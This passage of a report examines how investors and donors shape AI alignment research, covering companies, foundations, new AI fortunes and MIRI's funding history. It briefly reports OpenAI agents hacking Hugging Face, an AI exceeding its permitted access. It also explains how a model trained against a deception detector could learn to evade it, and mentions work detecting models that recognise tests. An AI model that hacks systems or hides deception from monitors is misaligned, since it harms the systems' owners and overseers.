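Conjecture may have chosen this agenda because it would sell. It had begun to assemble a product team a few months before the announcement. But its chief executive, Connor Leahy, also had a safety reason for leaving interpretability behind. In a 2023 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he argued that interpretability research would probably do more harm than good by default. Because the commercial and intellectual reasons both supported the same choice, it is impossible to tell from the company's statements which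 mattered more.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Control of the board had protected the founders' freedom to choose what to research, but the company still needed enough money to continue.

### Basic research at Goodfire

Goodfire has raised far more money than Conjecture did and has kept the same central topic. It sells a platform for examining, changing and monitoring AI models, and its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. Goodfire reports that it used interpretability to halve the rate at which a language model invented facts. It also examined a model that the company Prima Mente trained on biological data and identified a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease.

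These are real uses, but investors who bought shares at a valuation of $1.25 billion need Goodfire to become much more valuable. To make ten times their money, they need it to be worth at least $12.5 billion. Goodfire says it is putting more energy into training, which would bring it closer to the work AI developers spend billions on. It gives a scientific reason for this, saying that today's developers feed data to a model and watch its scores without knowing why the model changes. Goodfire wants to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and alter them deliberately.

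Some alignment researchers worry about using interpretability tools to train models. If training rewards a model whenever a detector finds no sign of deception in its internal activity, the model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses, which would also make the detector less useful for catching deception. Researchers can test for this with a different detector that was not used in training, but a customer who wants better behaviour may be satisfied before anyone runs that test.

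Goodfire still pays for research on open questions. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) disputes the standard view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. This apparent mixing had led Conjecture to polytopes four years earlier. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. If Cammarata is right, researchers may have less need for tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Goodfire's competitors can use the finding too.

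The company's other recent work covers a similar range. In June 2026 it published research on predicting, before training starts, what a model will learn from a dataset. Developers would probably pay for this. It also published a way to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested, and a study of why larger models learn more.

Goodfire argues that basic research will lead it to more powerful tools, which gives its investors a reason to tolerate work with no immediate use. That reason applies to open questions about interpretability, but not to other research agendas. It is also unclear how much of this research would have happened without Goodfire, because it recruited from frontier companies and universities, where some of its staff would have kept studying similar questions. But Goodfire gives these researchers another place to work if a large company loses interest, as Anthropic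 did for Leike when he left OpenAI.

### Investors who agreed to wait

Safe Superintelligence seems to be a counterexample to the idea that investors need a product soon. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Leike, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In a joint announcement with the company, NVIDIA (2026) describes it as having one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. The company says on its website that this plan insulates it from short-term commercial pressures.

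In March 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $30 billion, when it had about 20 employees and no revenue. If a company that built superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion, $30 billion is a fair price for a 0.3% chance of building it, ignoring the time investors would have to wait for a return. Hype about AI capabilities can therefore attract funding for research that has no customers yet, but the investors' patience depends almost entirely on that hype.

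The founders used their independence in 2025, when Meta tried to buy the company and Sutskever refused, although a sale is one of the main ways venture investors get their money back. Gross then left for Meta.

Safe Superintelligence keeps its work secret, so nobody outside the company can say whether its research has changed. NVIDIA says that it decided to invest after getting rare access to the research, and that Safe Superintelligence has spent two years on a new direction intended to make AI both powerful and robustly aligned. Safe Superintelligence pays its researchers, but other alignment researchers cannot test their results, build on them or learn from their failures while the work stays secret.

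The secrecy also makes it impossible to say how much of the money supports alignment. Nvidia's planned $5 billion is more than double the estimate in Manifund's main table of what outside funders will give to AI safety in 2026, but the company receiving it has to make its system superintelligent as well as safe. The deal will increase that company's computing power about tenfold using Nvidia's systems, so some of the investment may return to Nvidia as sales. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's future computing platforms. That gives researchers a task that directly serves the investor, though nothing suggests that it displaced their own plans.

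### The filter of who can raise money

None of the four organisations has published a complaint that investors forced it to change topic. Founders have good reasons to keep quiet about such a dispute, so their silence is weak evidence that none occurred. There is better evidence that both people and topics are filtered at the start.

Safe Superintelligence could raise as much as it did largely because of Sutskever's reputation. He had helped create the image-recognition system that won the 2012 contest, and he later led research at OpenAI. Few other founders could have sold shares in a secret project on such terms. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, also had a track record with investors. Work-Bench's *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* says that the investment firm had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed his previous company. Gross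 had himself been an investor in the field, backing Conjecture two years before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

Less famous founders have a harder time. Coordinal, a small start-up that came out of an alignment training programme, spent much of early 2025 applying to charitable funders for grants and got none. It then raised $125,000 from a funder who had heard its pitch before and got back in touch through a contact at a shared office. By early 2026 it was winding down. Its trouble was not only with investors, since charitable funders had turned it down too.

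Choosing an agenda that appeals to investors does not guarantee survival either. Leap sold interpretability tools before Goodfire existed, but by 2025 it was no longer on Arb Research's list. Investors may have judged Goodfire's team or results to be better, or Leap may have started too early. To measure how investors select alignment research, one would need to know which researchers approached them, what those researchers proposed and which investors turned them down. Venture funds do not normally release that information, and many researchers with theoretical agendas presumably never ask for investment.

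Investors also differ in what they want. Anthropic joined Goodfire's 2025 funding round, which Longterm Wiki describes as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Anthropic has its own reasons to want better interpretability, so it might value the research even if the shares never rose. Such an investor is partly funding research for its scientific value, although its ability to invest still depends on the boom.

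### Does revenue free researchers from donors?

Conjecture's founders argued from the beginning that a company with products would have more freedom than a charity. If many investors wanted shares, the founders could choose those who shared their aims and promise researchers several years of secure work. The months they later lost to donors strengthened the argument. A small group of donors with similar views can be as demanding as any investor, and researchers who disappoint them have few other sources of funding.

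Revenue gives researchers this freedom only after it covers the cost of earning it. Suppose a start-up employs 20 people to build and sell a product, at $250,000 each, or $5 million a year in total. If annual sales are $3 million, the product uses up $2 million that could have gone to research. If sales reach $8 million, the remaining $3 million can pay for 12 researchers. Even then, venture investors will usually want the company to spend its surplus on growth.

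Before it reaches that point, a start-up has to satisfy both customers and investors, and its most capable engineers may be the ones its research needs most. Conjecture said it had set up its product work to avoid taking resources from research. In a later description of itself, the company mentioned customers and business demand alongside its safety goals, but did not say how staff divided their time.

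Commercial founders can also support research by donating their own money. Manifund's tally lists Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Elicit, as contributing about $100,000 to the first round of Lightcone Commons. That money can fund research on subjects that don't interest Elicit's customers. It also makes Stuhlmüller one more donor whom other researchers have to persuade.

### Research that has no customer

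Investors' willingness to wait for Safe Superintelligence suggests that a lack of customers today matters less to them than whether they will eventually own something valuable. A proof that a certain kind of AI will let people switch it off is hard to own, because once it is public, every developer can use it for free. Keeping it secret to sell it would defeat the researcher's purpose, since fewer developers would use it and the world would be less safe. Much work on agent foundations has this problem, as does research whose main result is a warning against building a certain system.

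Such research depends on much smaller sums. According to Manifund, the Corrigibility Research Fund received more than 100 applications in its first round and could support eight of them, giving out $132,000 in total. Goodfire's latest funding round raised more than 1,100 times as much. The applications may not all have been good, and theorists need less equipment than a company that runs experiments on enormous models. But since most applicants went unfunded, a shortage of people who want to do the work cannot fully explain why the field is so small.

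Some funds try to avoid the problem by backing both charities and companies. Halcyon Futures offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers and up to $3 million to new charities. It also invests in companies, usually up to $5 million but sometimes much more. A founder whose work has no market can therefore ask the same fund for a grant, although the limit is lower. Halcyon's $500 million of follow-on funding averages about $17 million for each of its 30 launches. But that total covers cybersecurity and biosecurity as well as AI safety and does not separate charities from companies, so readers cannot tell from it whether the charities found enough money to grow.

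Other funders also mix philanthropy and business. Eric Schmidt invested in Goodfire, and the science foundation he funds with Wendy Schmidt ran a call for interpretability proposals in 2026, so their money supports this research through both shares and grants. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to help train AI models, has set aside $5 million for safety research and will fund small start-ups as well as universities and charities. It excludes start-ups that sell AI training data, which keeps its money away from potential competitors.

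Coefficient Giving has tried to remove the profit motive from its investments. Manifund reports that by default it donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. This approach lets Coefficient Giving back a company that is useful for safety but unlikely to earn investors a large return. The company will still need customers or another funder when that money runs out.

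## How do donors' AI wealth and beliefs reach the research they fund?

Donors can fund research that no customer will ever buy, so theorists whom no investor would back can still apply for grants. But many of the largest donors made their money in technology, so they have more to give when AI shares rise. They may also spend faster if improvements in AI systems convince them that the dangers are closer.

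A donor's spending on alignment research is the product of three numbers:

Spending = fortune × share given away each year × share of gifts that goes to alignment

Share prices change the size of a donor's fortune, while beliefs change how much of it the donor gives away and how much of that goes to alignment. For example, a donor with $10 billion who gives away 4% a year, a quarter of it to alignment, spends $100 million a year on alignment. If the fortune doubles, that spending rises to $200 million. If the fortune stays the same but the donor becomes convinced that powerful AI is near, gives away 8% and puts half of it into alignment, the spending rises to $400 million.

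A donor who becomes richer but keeps the same beliefs can increase funding for every agenda they support at the same rate. A change in beliefs is more likely to change each agenda's share of the funding, because a donor who expects powerful AI within three years has less reason to fund research that needs ten.

### Coefficient Giving's growing budget

Both routes appear in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

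The post gives two main reasons. First, many experts now expect AI to transform the world sooner than they used to. The head of the programme now expected this earlier too, because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the AI companies' revenue growth and daily experience of using AI. Second, new donors may soon arrive, and Coefficient Giving wants organisations to start growing before that money comes because they need time to hire and plan. The prospect of AI wealth can therefore affect research before anyone sells their shares.

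Revenue growth raises the value of AI companies, which makes donors who own shares in them wealthier, and it also helps persuade donors that AI matters. This makes it hard to separate the effects of wealth and beliefs by comparing share prices with grants.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation's total giving, which also covers causes such as global health and animal welfare, rose by more than 50% in 2025. Its AI safety funding rose by $183 million to $351 million. If that funding had grown by 50%, it would have reached about $252 million. By this rough estimate, a little under half of the increase matches the growth of the whole budget, and the rest came from giving AI safety a larger share. The true split could be quite different. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors, may have raised the whole budget partly because of AI, and gifts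 from other donors more than doubled to over $200 million.

The boom did not create Coefficient Giving's interest in the subject. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and later paid its own researchers to examine the beliefs behind its grants. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the team summed up the ideas it was testing as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." (Open Philanthropy was Coefficient Giving's name until November 2025.)

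Progress in AI did change the mind of Alexander Berger, the chief executive, though. He writes in the letter that he at first doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected progress to slow down, and each year it didn't. He now treats fast progress as the default, but admits in a footnote that extending a trend this way is also how bubbles form.

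Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later. By September, AI giving was on course to nearly triple, partly because the organisation had since sped up approvals by cutting several steps from the process.

### How a grant gets chosen

Even when a budget grows, a small number of people choose which topics to invite proposals on, whom to approach and which proposals to study closely. Each choice favors some research agendas over others.

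In early 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical research and listed 21 areas it wanted to fund. Most involved experiments on language models, such as tests of whether a model pretends to share its developer's goals, methods for controlling untrusted models, and ways to read a model's internal activity. A few allowed for theory or entirely new approaches to aligning a superintelligence.

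Berger's letter attributes the timing to staff having concluded that more capable models made safety experiments easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked promising research directions. Partly because of the call, the technical safety team made over 200 grants worth $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. These sums are smaller than the totals in the September post because they exclude most work on security and training.

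The donor's staff were responding to better tools, which supports the explanation that experimental work grew because it became more feasible. But the call also increased experimental work's advantage, because a researcher already working on a listed area could apply with little extra effort, while someone with an unlisted idea had to persuade the staff that it belonged there. The list may also have influenced people who received no funding, as in the Swedish funding calls, where unsuccessful applicants moved towards the advertised topic as fast as the winners did.

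According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through open calls. Staff identify something the field lacks, sketch an organisation that could supply it and look for a founder. In September 2026 they launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to the September post, staff of frontier AI companies could often do more good by starting their own projects.

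This method can fund work that nobody has proposed. It also depends on whom the staff know and trust, which favours researchers with contacts at the large companies and established nonprofits. It does not always favour conventional experimental work. For example, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to help set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after first speaking with him, though a less famous mathematician would probably have waited longer.

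The shortage of grant-makers also pushes funders toward large projects. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grant teams, so a budget of $1 billion comes to about $23 million each. Suppose carefully reviewing a $200,000 project takes one week and reviewing a $20 million project takes four. In 40 working weeks, a grant-maker could approve $8 million of small projects or $200 million of large ones. A theorist who needs little more than a salary therefore takes more staff time per dollar than a large project does.

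The grants fit this arithmetic. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Redwood Research, where AI control began, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving's staff also encourage successful groups to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries. This helps agendas that can turn extra money into experiments.

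According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund, which was one of the main sources of small grants, made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Newer programmes have replaced some of this funding. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. That may pay for a few weeks of work but not for a research career. Another small programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for its first round and funded 33.

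Some people in the field find the shortage of grant-makers puzzling. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes tens of millions of dollars using part-time evaluators hired for a month or two, and they argue that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same. Coefficient Giving's staff reply that much of their effort goes into planning and finding founders, which takes more time and knowledge than choosing among applications. They also say that a good organisation may lack money because nobody has had time to look at it again. An unfunded agenda may therefore never have been seriously assessed, and its lack of money may not reflect its quality.

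### A donor who changed course

Coefficient Giving's staff recommend grants, but the donors can refuse to pay for them. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, stopped funding several small areas, including wild animal and invertebrate welfare and research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. It also stopped supporting Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers publish and argue. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants used up his attention and reputation as well as his money.

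These areas made up a small part of the foundation's giving, and none was a main alignment agenda. The case is still useful because technology shares were rising at the time and the donors could afford to continue, so a fall in wealth cannot explain the decision. Moskovitz's reasons also had more to do with the burden on him than with poor results.

Other donors can sometimes step in. Longview Philanthropy has run a private fund for work on digital minds. Organisations can also prepare by drawing on several funders. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, says effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder, in an Associated Press report on the new AI fortunes that KQED published. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find where a donation does the most good, and many donors to AI safety belong to it.

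In 2026 Moskovitz returned to part of this community by offering about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a shared grant programme announced by Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure. Independent evaluators choose the projects that receive most of that money, so the offer does not mean that he has changed his mind about the areas he left.

### Fellowships, forums and prizes

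Donors also pay for much of the training that brings people into the field, so they influence who will be able to apply for a grant five years later. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), for example, is a fellowship in which newcomers work with established researchers. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a project that some students ran in their spare time and that later became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

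Fellows tend to learn the agendas of the mentors available to them, much like the newcomers in Holman and Bruner's simulation. If few people are qualified to work on an agenda, donors' earlier choices may be part of the reason.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field recruits people and spreads its ideas. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods for producing knowledge. They analysed its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, and concluded that community-building and research reinforce each other.

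They illustrate this with an imagined student. The student joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and finds forums where people debate the same questions. Career advice from this community leads to a job at a company that builds language models, and the student spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. The same community has suggested the problem, the job and the standards for judging an answer, without anyone paying the student to change topic.

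A forum can help an unusual idea survive, because a researcher without a university post can publish there and get criticism for free. It can also narrow the field if readers reward only familiar kinds of argument. Prizes attract more work than they pay for. If a donor offers $100,000 for the best work on a question and 200 people enter, most of them will have worked on the donor's question unpaid.

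Ahmed described a more direct effect of money in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, paid for some computer science professors to spend a term on research instead of teaching. Some of them saw this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the beliefs behind it. Ahmed also criticised the community for not disclosing its connections. She and her colleagues had found forum posts that advised people to play down a project's links to effective altruism.

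This research is good evidence of how a shared outlook spreads, but it does not measure how many researchers changed direction. Measuring that would require comparing people's work before and after they joined a forum, entered a competition or received a grant. The professors who took FTX money may already have wanted to do the research it paid for.

Ahmed is also a critic of the field and told Hendrix that speculative risks were distracting policymakers from problems they could solve. Some of those risks have since become more concrete. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. The community could be right about the danger even if it recruits people through its own forums.

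The community also has ties to people outside it. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps who writes safety papers with whom and finds that researchers with both academic and company credentials connect academia and industry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts more weight on the community's separation from academia, arguing that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's burdens but may also have lost some of its strengths.

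### New fortunes, promised and paid

The field's donors could soon have far more money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at about $79 billion, using the price from the company's last private funding round. According to KQED, the same pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, which is about 40% more.

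| Source | Promise | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares, or $112 billion at the listing price | Voluntary and revocable, with timing and recipients uncertain |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, or about $75 billion at $1.5 trillion | Few details of governance or recipients |
| Anthropic's employees | Individual gifts, which the company matches | Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
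| OpenAI Foundation | More than $1 billion within a year, across all its programmes | Nearly $200 million paid by late September |

Even a small part of this money would matter to alignment research. One per cent of the founders' pledge is about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Spread over ten years, that would be about $110 million a year, more than Longview gave to AI safety in 2025.

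But most of the money may go to causes other than alignment research. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic plans to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company. The Public Benefit Fund is for other giving, and the company's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI affects. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) adds that the fund might give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic had said little about which causes it would support. The fund could therefore become one of the world's largest charitable organizations without paying for any outside alignment research.

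Employees' donations may matter more to the field. Anthropic offered to match early employees' donations three to one, so a gift of $1 million in shares became $4 million. The company says about half its employees take part in donation matching. This giving has already affected its accounts. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash charitable expense.

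A gift can still take years to reach a researcher. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity until the donor picks a recipient. The donor gets the tax benefit immediately and cannot take the money back, but has no deadline for giving it to a charity. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

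The OpenAI Foundation has the same gap between its wealth and its grants. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Olson. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By November it had neither named the recipients nor given alignment researchers a way to apply. Manifund also notes that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the programme. The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, so it funds research on model safety while overseeing and partly owning an AI company.

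### Will Anthropic's money favour research that suits Anthropic?

Some critics within effective altruism expect the new wealth to tilt the field, even if every donor is sincere. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic attracts people who already believe that a safety-minded company should build frontier AI.
2. Those people become rich and give to causes they know, often with help from the same advisers.
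3. Groups whose work Anthropic can use, such as developers of safety tests, grow faster than groups that want the company to slow down or stop.
4. Researchers who depend on this money become less willing to publish findings that could hurt its source.

The first three steps are selection, and the fourth is redirection. As with the heart drugs, all four can happen without a donor giving an order or a researcher being dishonest.

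The argument is strongest for policy groups and for organisations that test Anthropic's models, because their conclusions could lead directly to restrictions on the company. It is weaker for most alignment research. Interpretability, control and scalable oversight are all compatible with building more capable systems, so Anthropic's interests give its staff little reason to prefer one of them to another. The conflict would be clearer for research that tried to show that no version of current training methods can produce a trustworthy system. Theoretical agendas that propose replacing those methods could also lose funding.

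The founders' voting rights make the concern more serious. Under the planned structure that Sataua describes, the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Each founder keeps a say in those votes as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares, fund research on AI safety and still help run the company the research might criticise. A separate trust limits this power by appointing most of the board.

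Wealth from Anthropic shares doesn't necessarily lead donors to protect the company. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet the priorities Manifund lists for his giving include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. But his example may not predict how employees will give, because he was already a prominent funder of research on AI risk when he invested, whereas thousands of employees will be deciding what to fund for the first time.

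Donors may also prefer research that Anthropic can use because they think it is the most likely to work. That belief could be correct, and many donors held it before they owned any shares. It would lead to the same mix of grants as a financial motive, so counting grants could not distinguish the two. Continuing to fund a group after it published damaging findings about Anthropic would be better evidence of a donor's independence.

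As tests, the critics predict that within five years money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than average. The first result would show dependence but not bias. The second would be stronger evidence of bias, although a group can also grow slowly because it is badly run or its proposals are unpopular. A fair comparison would need groups with similar records, including those that applied for money and got none.

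Funders and AI companies are connected by jobs as well as money. Joe Carlsmith, who led the research on Coefficient Giving's beliefs about AI, left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Berger's letter says that some people the organisation tries to hire consider safety jobs at AI companies equally useful, and could earn millions of dollars a year there. A grant-maker who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. There is no evidence that this has influenced a particular grant, but rules about share ownership would not prevent such influence.

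### Giving up the shares or refusing the money

Coefficient Giving's main safeguard is its policy of donating its AI company shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Tuna and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic. According to KQED, they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it.

These steps remove a personal reward, but they don't separate charitable budgets from the boom. If Anthropic's shares rise, the nonprofit that holds the stake has more to give away. Coefficient Giving also supports the malaria charity with cash, and in August 2026 it announced $212 million for the charity's bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the donated shares became very valuable, Coefficient Giving might decide that the charity needed less cash and spend the difference elsewhere, thereby benefiting indirectly from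 the company's success. That is only a possibility, and a much weaker incentive than owning the shares.

Astralis Foundation has a stricter safeguard and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. No single donor dominates the fund, and Manifund reports that it had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August. It is therefore better placed to fund criticism of the companies. But Astralis concentrates on international cooperation and on safety and governance in Europe and Asia, so it is little help to a researcher who wants to work on interpretability or agent foundations. If every fund adopted the same rule, alignment research would also lose many of the donors who care about it most.

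### Funding rounds with several evaluators

Donors can also give up some control over where their money goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, asks several evaluators to estimate separately how much good more money would do at each applicant organisation. Software combines these estimates and allocates the budget in small steps, and the donors decide how much weight each evaluator gets.

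This can help unpopular agendas. Suppose 12 evaluators score projects from 0 to 10, and a strange theoretical project gets a 10 from one evaluator and 0 from the other 11, averaging 0.8. An ordinary committee would rank it far below a safe project that everyone scores 5. But if each evaluator directs a twelfth of a $60 million budget, the one who scored the strange project 10 has $5 million and can fund it alone. The fund deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator strongly supports.

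The evaluators' choices can surprise the organisers. In the fund's 2026 round, the organisers expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom track. Manifund reports that the track received $31.2 million, more than either of the other two tracks, Main and Fairness. Across the whole round, the evaluators recommended $63.1 million for 114 organisations, more than twice the upper end of the original estimate.

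All that money came from two people, Tallinn ($34.1 million) and Moskovitz ($29 million), although the method brought in a wider range of judgements. The donors also kept the final decision. The fund's managers admitted that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go forward, and that the process had caused confusion and delays. In October the fund withdrew a grant recommendation for the alignment theorist John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable, though it did not criticise his research.

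Lightcone Commons uses a similar system with more donors. Tallinn offered $10 million if others contributed the same amount, which gave him a reason to want a broader group. The 15 evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, alongside people with very different views. This mix makes the group as a whole unlikely to favour research convenient to AI companies. Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round but had not published the results by 1 November, so outsiders could not yet check which agendas the evaluators had chosen.

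## Why did agent foundations stay small while other alignment theory won large grants?

In June 2024 the best-known agent foundations team had to leave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's leaders no longer expected the team's work to succeed in time. Two years later Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that also looks for mathematical reasons to trust AI systems. Neither group has a product to sell, so commercial value cannot explain the difference in funding.

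### Who paid for MIRI

MIRI is much older than the current AI boom. According to its 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations its main subject in 2013.

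MIRI at first relied on many fairly small gifts. *2015 MIRI summer fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) reports $631,957 from 263 donors, the institute's best result until then. The next year MIRI (2016) announced $300,000 from Blake Borgeson and a first grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and much larger sums followed.

| Year | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
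| 2017 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $1.01 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2017 | December fundraiser, 358 donors | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.65 million over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | about $7.7 million |
| 2021 | The same anonymous investor | $15.6 million, spread over five years |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum | $4.4 million |

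Open Philanthropy's four grants total about $14.6 million. The 2019 figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), and the 2020 figure comes from MIRI.

Cryptocurrency brought MIRI more, at least $22.6 million in 2017 and 2021. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that the December 2017 fundraiser raised twice its highest target and that 66% of the total was cryptocurrency. In 2021, an investor gave tokens that MIRI sold at once. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the money in each of the next four years and the rest from 2025. This limit turned the gains from one very good year in the cryptocurrency markets into a steady income.

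MIRI's largest patrons therefore owed their wealth to the cryptocurrency boom rather than the AI boom. Swings in the cryptocurrency market still affected the institute. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) suggests that falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have reduced gifts from these donors.

### Open Philanthropy's doubts

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research unusually closely before its first grant. MIRI picked five recent results that it considered especially good, four of which had been written up. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the reading of those four, and eight outside academics also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research might matter. The advisers and staff then discussed the research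 for a day.

Most reviewers found the work technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what a bright graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

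Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It made the grant partly to recognise MIRI's early work on alignment and partly because it distrusted its own assessment. It also saw value in supporting people who thought differently from the rest of the field, and expected other funders to be less interested in them.

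Open Philanthropy had reason to be unsure. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the research was going well. Open Philanthropy could find only one outside reviewer for the most specialised paper, and that reviewer thought it was impressive. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic. Amodei and Olah, machine-learning researchers who later co-founded Anthropic, may have judged the work by the standards of their own field.

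A year later, Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, or about half of MIRI's budget. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the increase mainly to an outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of one MIRI result, logical induction. Open Philanthropy's advisers had known about the result in 2016, before MIRI wrote it up. Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because by then it had funded several other groups.

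### When can an agent trust its successor?

Reviewers found agent foundations work hard to judge, and the problem that Demski (2024) calls "tiling agents" in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* shows why. An AI may be able to rewrite itself or build a more capable successor, and the problem is to find the conditions under which the new version will keep the properties that made the old one safe.

In an early version of the problem, an agent acts only if it can prove, using a fixed set of mathematical rules *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same policy. The agent might reason like this:

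1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The second step looks harmless, but the agent has to prove it using *T*, and a 1955 result in logic called Löb's theorem gets in the way:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves P, then P", then *T* proves P.

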